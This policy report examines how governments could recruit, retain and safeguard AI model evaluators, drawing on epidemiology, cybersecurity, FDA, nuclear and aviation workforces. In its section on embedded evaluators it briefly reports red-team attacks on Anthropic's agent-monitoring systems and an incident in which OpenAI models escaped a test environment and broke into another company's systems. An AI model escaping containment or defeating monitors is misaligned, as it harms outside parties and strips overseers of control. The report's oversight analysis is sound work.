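Fellowship graduates had less protection than trainees. Many of the probationary workers CDC dismissed in early 2025 had just moved from its fellowships into full-time jobs, the move the fellowships were meant to encourage. New staff at the US AI testing centre would face a similar risk, because their first year can be a trial period.

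There are also fewer jobs to move into. By February 2026 CDC's workforce was 26.7% smaller than in September 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science*, and in October ABC News' *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) reported that the agency was still slow to hire. CDC's 90% comes from a 2023 survey, taken before those jobs disappeared, and the next survey may well be worse. To keep a steady supply of AI evaluators, a government would be safer giving the training its own budget line and funding the permanent posts that follow it. Khan asked for much the same for the EIS, a fully funded cohort of 80 to 100 officers.

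### No rival employer with far higher pay

Epidemiology is an optimistic guide to retention in AI evaluation, mainly because of pay. Governments do most outbreak investigation and few private firms need it, so much of what trainees learn is, in Becker's terms, specific to the public sector. That may be why only eight of the 223 Ugandan and Zimbabwean graduates who stayed in their countries had joined private firms. But AI companies need the skills that an evaluation body teaches, and they pay far more for them than governments do.

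Many field epidemiologists are doctors who could probably earn more treating patients, including 15 of the 47 officers in the EIS class of 2025 and nearly half of the German graduates who answered the survey. Most of the German respondents stayed in public service anyway, which suggests that people who care about the work will accept a moderate loss of pay. Some AISI staff turned down far larger offers, which suggests that some people will accept a much larger loss, but nobody knows how many.

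Emigration is the closest parallel in these records to a very large pay gap. Zimbabwe's economy was deteriorating when Mukanga and colleagues counted graduates, and half of the first 22 who were still alive had left the country. In Uganda, 42 of the first 49 had stayed. The numbers are small, and people also left Zimbabwe for reasons other than pay. Still, the two programmes had similar designs and shared curricula and staff, so the training is unlikely to explain the difference in retention. If evaluators respond to AI salaries as Zimbabwe's early graduates responded to jobs abroad, a body that planned on 85% retention would run out of experienced staff within a few years.

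Measuring retention by field would also be more misleading for evaluators than for epidemiologists. An epidemiologist who moves from a ministry to a charity is usually still working towards the same ends. An evaluator who moves from AISI to a safety team at Anthropic or OpenAI would count as having stayed in AI safety, even though she had left government for a company whose models it tests. Evaluation bodies should therefore record the name of each leaver's employer one, three and five years after departure, the same intervals at which CDC already surveys EIS graduates. Payroll records would show who was still in government, including people who never answer surveys.

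## Audits of other government technical workforces

Four US workforces are a less encouraging comparison for AI evaluators than field epidemiology is. Federal cybersecurity specialists have skills that banks and software companies also hire for, while drug investigators and nuclear inspectors each oversee a single powerful industry.

Much of the public evidence on these workforces comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and from inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments. An audit can establish how many posts are empty, how long recruits take to train and whether an agency has obeyed the law. For example, GAO examined data and documents from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), interviewed its officials and investigators, and heard from six industry groups for a report on drug inspections that Congress ordered in a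 2023 spending law. Legislators tend to order audits of programmes that worry them, so audited workforces probably look worse than average. The studies of epidemiology training, many of them by people close to the programmes, are probably too favourable.

### CyberCorps: study in return for service

The US government set up CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service in 2000 to increase the supply of new government cybersecurity staff. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs it with the government's personnel office and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Students receive tuition and a stipend. In return, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2022), they must work full-time in a qualifying job for as long as the scholarship lasted. Graduates who do not serve may have to repay the money.

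MeriTalk reported that by 2022 the programme had awarded $621 million to about 4,700 people. That is roughly $132,000 each. A service agreement is one answer to the problem Becker described of paying for general training, because the trainee repays the cost in work before she can leave freely.

The agreement keeps people only while the debt is large compared with what another employer would offer. An AI company paying a recruit $1 million a year could cover a $132,000 debt with a signing bonus. Service agreements might therefore retain most new graduates but not the few whom AI companies want most. A government could forbid companies to pay off the debt directly, but they could offer a slightly higher salary instead.

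CyberCorps placed well over 90% of its early graduates. According to U.S. *Senate Report 115-263*, a later Senate bill gave priority to placing at least 80% of recipients in federal agencies and opened the programme to some non-profit organisations that run critical infrastructure.

Placement is a weak measure of what the government gets for its money, because a graduate who leaves the day her obligation ends still counts as a success. The appendices to NSF's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2023) cover placement rates by year, placement by agency and students released from their obligations, but none is devoted to how many people stayed on after their service. The Senate bill would have required NSF to evaluate hiring and retention and report at least every three years. *The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and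 Emerging Technology, reports that university staff who run the scholarships said the programme should look beyond 100% federal placement. They also wanted action on the wait for security clearances, a problem Wallich criticised in Britain.

GAO's 2022 audit was mainly about administration. It found that NSF and the personnel office had fully met 13 of the programme's 19 legal requirements and partly met the other six. More seriously, NSF had no strategy for identifying and reducing risks to the programme. GAO warned that this left NSF unable to limit the damage if something went wrong.

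Every January, hundreds of CyberCorps scholars attend a compulsory career fair in Washington, where dozens of agencies look for recruits. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that federal hiring freezes in 2025 closed off many of the jobs the scholars had promised to take, and that many recruits faced debt. Their agreement required them to serve without requiring the government to employ them, although in the programme's first years it had released graduates if no federal job was available.

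A scholarship for AI evaluators would need a similar release clause. Without one, good applicants would be right to count the risk against it. It would also need vacancies for its graduates. In September 2026, none of the six teams at the US AI testing centre was hiring.

### Homeland Security's attempt to pay more

DHS took the more direct approach of raising salaries. Its Cybersecurity Talent Management System replaced the General Schedule, the federal government's ordinary pay grades, for cybersecurity jobs. The new system gave managers more freedom over jobs, salaries and benefits, according to Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019).

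Congress authorised the DHS cyber talent management system in 2014. In 2019 DHS planned to launch it in early 2020, but it did not open until 2021. DHS then hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September 2022. With about a month to go, it had hired about four people, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent is slow* (2022). Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) reported that the total had reached 80 by April 2023.

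As of June 2024, the department had made 345 offers and had 189 people working under the system, or about 55 for every 100 offers, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot* (2024). Some of the others presumably declined, while some may have been waiting for clearance or had already left, and the totals do not separate these groups. A body deciding whether to raise its pay would need that breakdown, because higher pay does little for people who have accepted and are stuck in vetting.

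Eric Hysen, chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), conceded that "it took us too long" to start the department's cybersecurity hiring programme after Congress authorised it, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*. The first hire took six months. The department's inspector general later found that the programme had produced several hundred hires since 2021, against an estimate of 2,000, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The inspector general attributed the department's wider trouble hiring cybersecurity, IT and AI staff to inconsistent practices across its agencies, complicated clearance rules and a pay gap with private firms.

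Pay is an odd item on that list, because DHS had built a system to raise it. The new salaries may still have been too low, or too few managers may have used the system for them to matter. AISI's pay ceiling has not changed since at least 2025, and the lesson is that raising it would help only if AISI could also make offers quickly. AISI was better placed than DHS to do so, because its Class Approvals relied on an exemption already in British law.

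Paying extra for scarce skills also requires checking who has them. DHS's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran a separate bonus scheme to keep its cyber specialists. The inspector general found that it was paying people without critical cybersecurity backgrounds, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. An evaluation body could easily make the same mistake with a technical allowance, particularly if managers use it to keep people who do no testing. Interviews with a practical test, repeated at promotion, would be a sensible safeguard.

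GAO checked five departments against 15 recommended practices for planning a cybersecurity workforce. DHS fully met 14, far more than any other department, so by this measure its hiring shortfall did not come from a lack of planning. The Commerce Department, which houses the US AI testing centre, fully met three and failed to meet nine. The scores reflect what departments had documented, and the DHS record suggests that a department can plan well on paper and still hire slowly. Even so, Commerce's score is a poor starting point for a centre that must compete with AI companies for staff.

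### The FDA's missing investigators

FDA investigators visit factories in the United States and abroad to check how companies make medicines. In November 2021 the agency had 25 vacancies on its drug inspection staff. According to RAPS's *GAO finds persistent challenges*, vacancies rose to 55 in fiscal year 2022 and 73 in 2023, then fell to 51 by June 2024.

Vacancies are an awkward measure of attrition because they also rise when an agency creates new posts and fall when it hires beginners. They could therefore drop from 73 to 51 even if experienced staff kept leaving. The FDA said that vacancies and the large number of inexperienced investigators had limited how many inspections it could do. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA struggles to retain inspectors* reports that the agency carried out 621 foreign and 444 domestic inspections in fiscal 2023, a total 36% lower than in 2019. The pandemic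 interrupted inspections between those years, so staffing may not account for the whole fall.

The clearest evidence of how long recruits take to become useful comes from FDA investigators who inspect clinical research. GAO reported that they can need up to a year before they inspect alone. Between fiscal 2018 and July 2023, the agency failed to complete about 30% of one common type of inspection within the requested time. Officials and investigators blamed low pay and heavy travel. The FDA raised pay and helped repay student loans, and recruitment improved, but people kept leaving. The agency had not formally evaluated these measures, so no one could tell whether the loan repayments had kept anyone who would otherwise have left.

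GAO named travel, workload and work-life balance as remaining causes of attrition among FDA drug investigators, and made a priority recommendation that the agency develop plans to address them. The health department, the FDA's parent, agreed. Fierce Pharma's *GAO takes FDA to task over lagging plant inspections, recommends action plan* quotes GAO's warning that "potential solutions may not allow FDA to meet its inspection needs". Cutting each investigator's travel means fewer inspections now, but keeping it the same means more investigators leave and the rest have to travel more.

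AI evaluators could face the same problem, with release deadlines in place of flights. Companies set the release dates, and evaluators have to fit their tests around them. As staff numbers fall, each launch becomes more exhausting for those who are left. An evaluation body could protect its staff by agreeing in advance how many models it will test thoroughly each quarter, but it would then have to give some models lighter tests and say so publicly.

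### Nuclear inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at the power plants it oversees. According to the NRC, some of these resident inspectors served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, some worked in the industry and others came straight from university. Most have degrees in engineering or science. The NRC then teaches them its regulations and how to verify independently that plants comply. To qualify, a candidate must pass an examination by a board of at least three members.

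The training depends more on demonstrated skill than on classroom hours. NRC's *IMC 1245 Appendix C17* (2025) requires trainees to take a short list of courses and meet a set of performance requirements, much as field epidemiologists work through a list of tasks. Other courses are optional. According to NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics and Site Staffing*, the agency's regional offices typically wait until inspectors hold a basic certification before sending them to a plant.

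The inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to keep them from growing too close to plant staff. It discourages them from joining social activities that plant employees attend, and requires them to tell their managers about any existing relationships with plant staff or contractors. Until recently, they could spend no more than seven years at one plant, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022).

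In September 2025 the commissioners raised that limit to ten years because the NRC was still struggling to fill the posts. If every inspector stayed for the maximum, the change would cut the number of replacements by 30%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since some people leave well before the limit. The drawback is that inspectors have longer to get used to a plant's habits and managers. Researchers have used FDA data to test a related worry, that repeat visits by the same investigator turn up fewer problems.

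NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2025), the memorandum recording the decision, also widened the pool of applicants to include people with science backgrounds or equivalent experience. It made full-time telework for up to three years standard at the end of a tour, so that inspectors would not have to move again immediately. The commissioners asked for a later assessment of whether these changes worked. Because they made the changes at nearly the same time, it will be hard to tell which one mattered.

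The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the safety of nuclear weapons sites, has gone further and dropped its limit on resident tours, according to a comparison by the NRC. Time as a resident has some value there, but staff do not consider it necessary for promotion, which weakens the incentive to take a demanding post away from headquarters. AI evaluators stationed at a company could have the same problem if their managers overlooked them for promotion.

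Expertise can also go to waste when an agency is short of people. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group often critical of the industry, cites a survey in which 19% did not think the NRC properly considered inspectors' expertise when assigning them to sites. Its author, who had briefly taught at the NRC's training centre, remembered a student with 30 years' experience of one type of reactor who was learning the other type. Another student, just out of college, did very well in the course on that second type, but the NRC promptly sent that student to a plant of the first type. Two anecdotes from a critic cannot show how common such mismatches were, but an evaluation body could easily check its own assignments for them.

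### The four workforces compared

The four agencies tried quite different ways of attracting and keeping staff, and none of their measures comes with strong evidence that it worked.

| Workforce | Entry route | Time to independent work | Retention tool | Audited or official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCorps | Scholarship during a degree | No figure | Service as long as the scholarship, with debt for those who do not serve | 13 of 19 legal requirements fully met |
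| DHS talent system | Application outside the ordinary pay grades | No figure | Higher pay | Several hundred hires, against 2,000 estimated |
| FDA investigators | Recruitment, then training at the agency | Up to a year (clinical research) | Higher pay and student loan repayment (clinical research) | Drug inspection vacancies up from 25 to 51 in under three years |
| NRC resident inspectors | Navy, industry or university, then NRC training | After basic certification, with no fixed time | Longer tours, telework afterwards | Posts still hard to fill in 2025 |

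Auditors can rarely say what would have happened without a given measure. FDA drug inspection vacancies fell after 2023, but that could reflect better pay, a weaker job market or fewer authorised posts. GAO's account of the "root causes" of attrition relies heavily on what officials and current investigators say. People who have left for industry might give a different account, and current staff have some reason to complain about whatever they most want managers to change.

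The agencies could produce better evidence. The NRC could have raised the tour limit in some regions a year before the others and compared how many posts each group filled. Its regions already report data on their inspectors at least once a year under NRC's *IMC 0307 Appendix D*, so the comparison would have taken little extra work. An AI evaluation body is too small to divide into regions, but it could offer a retention payment to every other intake and compare how long recruits stayed. With 20 recruits in each intake, only a large difference would be convincing.

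### Government evaluators inside AI companies

Several American proposals in late 2026 would have put evaluators inside AI companies, much as the NRC puts inspectors inside power plants. The strongest is a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, had released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators in the companies to test models before internal use or release. Two rival bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would rely on independent verification organisations instead.

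A separate plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would give teams of federal examiners full access to companies' facilities and models, but only for national security matters. It cites as precedents the supervision of banks and nuclear plants and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. It gives no figures for the number of examiners the government would need or their pay.

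*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, discusses a related proposal for compulsory tests by the US centre before each release. It notes that a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the rule would have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools. It also suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run system could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

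If each of those five companies hosted a team of six, the 30 evaluators would use three-quarters of the 40 salaries that the centre's reported $10 million could cover, before it paid for any computing or tested any models from outside. Hiring could also be slow. DHS took seven years to open its special hiring system after Congress authorised it, whereas most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect after 18 months. If a law created the posts without new money and a fast way to hire, they might still be empty when the companies were ready to host evaluators.

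Small teams of private evaluators have found real problems while working on site at AI companies, but they could not examine everything. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of the non-profit METR spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

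The companies also decided how much access to give. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise. Government evaluators would be in a stronger position if they had a legal right of entry, as nuclear inspectors and bank examiners do.

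A year inside a company could also help train an evaluator, since she would learn things that AISI currently has to recruit people who already know. But she would also spend that year with colleagues who might offer her a job, which makes the unspoken promise in De Chiara and Schwarz's model easier to convey.

The NRC's safeguards would be harder to apply in AI. The NRC can move a nuclear inspector to one of dozens of other plants when her time at one is up. An AI evaluator would run out of companies after a few moves and would carry one developer's secrets to its rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting, supervision and cooling-off periods to protect those secrets, but a cooling-off period limits evaluators' later careers, and recruits who hoped to move into industry would probably want higher pay. Discouraging friendships would be harder still in a small field where many people already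 know one another, although evaluators could at least disclose their friendships.

Nuclear inspectors also check plants against detailed federal rules. AI companies mostly write their own safety rules, so an evaluator would have to rely more on her own judgement, and her managers would find it harder to notice if she had grown lenient. The SAFE draft would help by setting government standards. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to control the wording, with companies able to remove only sensitive information. When one evaluator replaces another, a government could use those reports to check whether the first had grown too familiar with the company. The two could work side by side for a month and write separate lists of problems. If the newcomer repeatedly found serious problems that her predecessor had seen every day and never reported,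 evaluators' tours would be too long.

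## Staff borrowed from industry

Governments can also borrow staff from AI companies. A borrowed specialist already knows how a developer builds and tests its models, and the government does not have to outbid her employer to hire her permanently. But she may still own shares in the company, and she will probably return to it.

### Four arrangements

People use the word "secondment" for several arrangements that carry quite different risks.

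In the simplest arrangement, which is not a secondment, the government hires someone who has left a company, pays her and directs her work. Jade Leung, AISI's technology chief for its first three years, was governance lead at OpenAI until she left in 2023 to join the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*. OpenAI had no job waiting for her, though a former employee may still own shares or hope to be rehired.

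An employee on loan from industry can work for the government while her company continues to pay her. DoD's *Cyber Information Technology Exchange Program (CITEP)* describes one such scheme at the US Defense Department, in which the lending organisation pays all salary and allowances. Stays last three months to a year, and the two sides can extend them by up to another year. Such schemes are uncommon in the United States because Congress has passed only a few laws that allow them, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*.

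When an employee takes a leave of absence to work for the government, her company stops her salary but keeps her job open, and the government employs and pays her. The US Tech Force recruits managers this way.

Under delegation, a regulator authorises a company's own employees to carry out official checks on the company's products. They stay at the company, which pays and manages them. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees much of Boeing's work this way.

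| Arrangement | Who pays | Who directs the work | Company shares | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring a former employee | Government | Government | Depends on the body's rules | No job to return to |
| Loan on the company's payroll | Company | Government, day to day | Usually kept | Returns to the company |
| Leave of absence | Government | Government | Under Tech Force, earlier awards keep arriving | Can return to the company |
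| Delegated checks | Company | Company, under the regulator's rules | Kept | Never left |

### Loans at the evaluation bodies

No public figure is known for how many evaluators at AISI, the AI Office or CAISI are on loan from companies or used to work at one. The named cases are mostly former employees, like Leung. The Star reports that AISI's staff come from intelligence agencies, academia and technology companies, but doesn't give shares. In the United States, the AI Safety Institute's leadership team in 2024 included a former OpenAI manager alongside academics and officials, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. As far as the public record shows, these bodies depend on industry for former employees and access to models, but hardly at all for staff on loan.

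Outside organisations have lent staff to DSIT, AISI's former parent department, though the known cases do not involve evaluators. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reports that the department took senior staff from the Ellison Institute of Technology and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, as well as an employee from the AI firm Faculty. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to the department to do the same job.

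Japan's AI Safety Institute borrows staff from companies and presents this as a normal way to join. Its recruitment guide, *AISIで一緒に未来をつくりませんか* (2025), describes full-time loans as the basic pattern but lets highly specialised people come for two or three days a week. The public agency that houses the institute signs a contract with the lending company and pays the company a salary set on the agency's own scale. Staff on full-time loan spend one day a month back at their company to report on their work and collect the company's requests.

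According to the guide, lenders can also receive the latest information that confidentiality rules allow, suggest what the institute should build, and still bid for its contracts, except on projects their employee works on directly. The institute had 35 staff at the time, 20 of them full-time, but has not published how many were on loan. Some loans come from ministries, which also provide staff through joint appointments. The director, Akiko Murakami, has a second job as group chief data officer of the insurer SOMPO, according to AISI Japan's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

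These arrangements would be alarming at a body that held unreleased models from several rival developers. The risk is lower at AISI Japan because it mostly writes guidance and builds testing tools for others. Its annual report, *AIセーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), lists the ability to run its own evaluations as a goal. If the institute develops that ability, it should probably drop the monthly reporting day first.

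South Korea's institute, which opened in 2024 inside a government-funded research institute, has no known public count of borrowed staff either.

### The US Tech Force

The best documented recent case of borrowing from AI companies is the US Tech Force, which the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) launched in December 2025. The administration had pushed more than 20,000 technologists out of government that year. OPM aimed to recruit about 1,000 for two-year terms, as employees of the agencies where they worked, at salaries of $150,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Defense One's *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reported that about 500 engineers had started by mid-November 2026.

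Most Tech Force recruits are early in their careers. The borrowed staff are mainly the engineering managers who lead them, and OPM expected more than 100 such managers. They come from about 30 partner companies, which nominate employees, offer training and promise to consider Tech Force graduates for jobs. The partners include OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google's public sector business. CAISI has agreements to test models from all four groups.

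The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* notes that Tech Force's listed projects focus on modernising government systems and adopting AI, not on testing models. It suggests adding evaluation work, partly because this would attract good recruits. If the programme did so, its rules on company shares would be relevant to evaluators.

### What the Justice Department decided about shares

Technology companies pay much of their staff's income in restricted stock units, which are promised shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in instalments while she stays at the company. People who resign usually lose any unvested shares, so leaving for a spell in government is expensive.

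Federal law forbids anyone but the government to pay an official for government work. OPM asked whether shares that vested during a leave of absence would count as such a payment, and in March 2026 the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (2026) concluded that generally they would not. The department's lawyers look for an intentional, direct link between the money and the government job. They weigh six factors:

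- how closely the agency deals with the company
- whether the employee can influence the government on the company's behalf
- whether the company has said it means to pay for government service
- whether the circumstances suggest some other motive
- whether people outside government get the same payments
- whether the company distributes the payments on a basis unrelated to government service

OPM's example was an employee who had received her stock award in December 2024, before anyone discussed Tech Force. The shares would vest every quarter for three years whether she was working at the company, on parental leave or in government. The lawyers therefore saw them as a reward for past work and a reason to stay with the company. They advised OPM to have companies make any discretionary awards before choosing whom to nominate, and warned that new awards during government service could break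 the law. Staff on government leave should also get no better benefits than colleagues on comparable leave.

A separate law forbids officials to work on matters in which they have a financial interest. For evaluators, the more important question is whether participants could stay out of any matter affecting their company. The opinion does not address this because OPM asked the department's lawyers to assume that participants would.

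The size of the share award matters. Suppose a manager has a $200,000 government salary and $900,000 of company shares vesting evenly over three years. She receives $300,000 a year from the company, 60% of her income. If its share price fell by a fifth after a damaging test result, she would lose $60,000 a year. But if she had to give up the shares to join the government, she would take a 60% pay cut, and she might well refuse.

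Several parts of the lawyers' reasoning would be hard to extend to an AI evaluation body. They imagined a large, publicly traded company with a varied business and declined to consider start-ups. OpenAI was not publicly traded when they wrote. They also relied on participants working on separate technology projects, outside policymaking posts, but an evaluator's findings can influence whether the government warns people about a model. The US testing centre, CAISI, deals mainly with a handful of developers, so it works closely with each of them. The lawyers suggested that a company with an unusually strong relationship to an agency might prudently avoid sending staff there, although the law would not require this. If OpenAI followed that advice, it would not lend staff to CAISI.

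Scott Kupor, OPM's director, expects to use the ruling widely. In *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (2026), he notes that it binds the whole executive branch, and he promises more exchange programmes. The lawyers said their conclusions could apply to other employers and employees in similar positions.

### Objections and the administration's reply

Ethics specialists doubted that keeping borrowed staff away from their own company's business would be enough. In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said the danger lay in the conflict-of-interest law, which the opinion barely discussed. He said that advising the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his time. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked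 why the government was replacing its existing staff with people who might be beholden to an outside employer. Michael Fallings, a public employment lawyer, wondered which employer they would be more loyal to.

Kupor replies that some risk of conflicts of interest is worth taking. In January 2026 he told an audience that ethics lawyers hated hearing him say so, but that he thought the problems were manageable, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump’s Tech Force hiring effort extends application deadline* (2026). In April he told Rogelberg (2026), in *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*, that he would not dismiss that risk. For example, he said OPM would not put a former private sector employee in a position to make a procurement decision.

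Barring borrowed staff from buying decisions is sensible for a programme that modernises government computers, where the obvious temptation is to steer a contract. It would do little for evaluators, who rarely buy anything from the companies they test. The comparable decisions for evaluators are what to test and what to publish.

In August 2026 CREW asked OPM's inspector general to investigate Kupor for promoting Tech Force while owning stock in Robinhood, a trading company and Tech Force partner. According to CREW's *IG must investigate OPM Director Scott Kupor’s potential financial conflicts of interest* (2026), he had reported sales of Robinhood stock worth between $1.7 million and $3.5 million. The complaint does not establish wrongdoing. CREW also argued that it was unclear what rules would govern participants when they returned to industry. This matters more in the long run because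 Kupor expects many of them to return. The partner companies have made no firm agreement to hire them, according to TechInformed, so recruits without a company job to return to have some reason to impress the partners while still in office.

Nobody has published evidence that a Tech Force participant favoured a company. The first participants have served less than a year, and the objections are predictions about what people with divided interests might do. OPM could allow an early test by publishing how many participants are on leave, from which companies, and how often each has had to step aside from a project.

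### Loans on the company's payroll

The Defense Department has stricter written rules for borrowed staff who stay on their company's payroll. Under eCFR's *Terms and conditions*, they are subject to the federal laws on bribery, conflicts of interest and disclosure of confidential information, as if they were government employees. The assignment gives them no right to a federal job, and they may not see trade secrets or any other non-public information that has commercial value to their employers.

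The Defense Department's rule would prevent most of the harm an AI company's employee could do inside an evaluation body, but also most of the good. Her employer would value information about a rival's unreleased model, so she could not help test it. Conflict-of-interest law would also keep her away from her own company's model. She could still build test environments or teach colleagues how to get better performance out of publicly available models.

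Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on digital security, has borrowed staff part-time since 2017 through a scheme called Industry 100. Participants need security clearance. They keep their jobs, and their employers still pay them. Many work for the centre one day a week or less. If 100 people each gave one day a week, the centre would gain the equivalent of 20 full-time specialists at almost no salary cost.

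Borrowing industry staff part-time limits how much they learn at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and how much the centre comes to depend on them. However, they return to their companies the next morning with whatever they have heard. The scheme is easier to defend because the NCSC advises companies and does not license or fine them, and because participants come from many firms and industries. No published study appears to have tested whether the scheme has changed the centre's advice.

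AISI could borrow staff from companies that have to defend themselves against AI, such as banks, hospitals and power companies, which have little to gain from making one developer's model look safe. A power company's security engineer could improve a simulation like "Cooling Tower", AISI's test involving industrial equipment, and tell evaluators how a real control room would react to an intruder. She would lack the inside knowledge of frontier models that AISI finds scarcest, so AISI would still need to hire former AI company staff.

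### Boeing employees who checked Boeing's aircraft

Delegating checks to a company can leave a regulator without the skill to question what the company tells it. The FAA has long relied on aircraft makers' own engineers to confirm that designs meet its rules. It used to appoint these engineers individually, and they reported to its staff. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the engineers itself, in its own unit.

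The FAA had a practical reason to delegate certification work to manufacturers. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that doing the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 people in the Boeing unit that did this work, or one for every 33.

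Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing had more than quadrupled how far the software could move the tail each time it activated. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the software to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on engineers acting for the FAA.

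The House transportation committee's majority staff reached harsher conclusions in September 2020. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this, and the investigators found no sign that any of them told the agency. Of the authorised employees who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% reported some undue pressure. The investigators also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on other safety questions, so more in-house skill would not have been enough by itself.

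Some official reviews blamed delegation, but in January 2020 a committee appointed by the transport secretary judged the certification system effective and recommended keeping delegation. Both views can be partly right. The same system had approved many safe aircraft, but a regulator that cannot follow a design change cannot tell when its delegates have missed something. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve new members of these company units individually and to give them FAA advisers.

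A government short of AI evaluators might accept developers' own results for routine tests. To keep its skills, it should rerun a random sample of the tests itself. If a company submits 200 results, ten of them wrong, and government evaluators rerun 20, they have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one of the wrong ones. The reruns would also give new evaluators regular practice, and managers would learn early if nobody on staff could still run a test.

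### Selling shares

Selling shares, or divestment, is the clearest safeguard because outsiders can check it. When Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic after joining AISI, he told the New York Times that with a mortgage it "wasn't a trivial decision". Selling can mean giving up a large gain. By May 2026, an Anthropic holding worth $100,000 at the start of 2023 was heading for about $22 million, before allowing for new shares issued to later investors.

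Few people would give up that much, so a strict rule would probably exclude some of the most knowledgeable recruits. Governments can make compliance cheaper. American tax law lets officials who sell assets to comply with ethics rules postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in approved holdings, such as diversified funds. Shares that have not vested are harder to deal with, because the employee does not own them yet and cannot sell them. She could give them up, or the company could hand them over early so she could sell them. The Justice Department approved an early handover in 2002, but the company had made similar agreements with former employees for other reasons. An early handover arranged specially for evaluators would look more like a payment for government service.

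Divestment removes only a borrowed evaluator's financial interest in the old employer. It does not affect their friendships there or their hopes of another job. Economists' capture and skill-signalling accounts disagree about the effect of those hopes. Divestment still seems a reasonable minimum for anyone with access to unreleased models.

### Stepping aside from cases

Recusal, in which an official stays out of matters that affect her own interests, works well in an agency with thousands of cases, but CAISI has testing agreements with only five companies. An evaluator who recused herself only from testing her former employer's models could still test those of the other four companies. But a bad result for a rival could raise the value of her shares in her former employer, and a common standard would affect every developer. If she recused herself from all of these matters, she would have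 almost no work left.

Recusing evaluators from tests of their former employers' models wastes the knowledge the government recruited them for. A former OpenAI engineer is probably most useful on OpenAI's models, since she knows where their weaknesses are likely to be. As a compromise, former employees who have sold their shares could advise on how to test their old company's models, while colleagues run the tests, interpret the scores and decide what to publish. People on leave from a company or on its payroll should have no part in testing its models. An evaluation body could easily name the recused evaluators alongside each result it publishes.

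### Waiting periods

A cooling-off period delays a former official's move to a company she dealt with, or limits what she can do there. The main US law lets former officials take such jobs but bars them from lobbying the government about particular cases they handled. Some senior bank examiners, however, must wait a year before working for a bank they examined.

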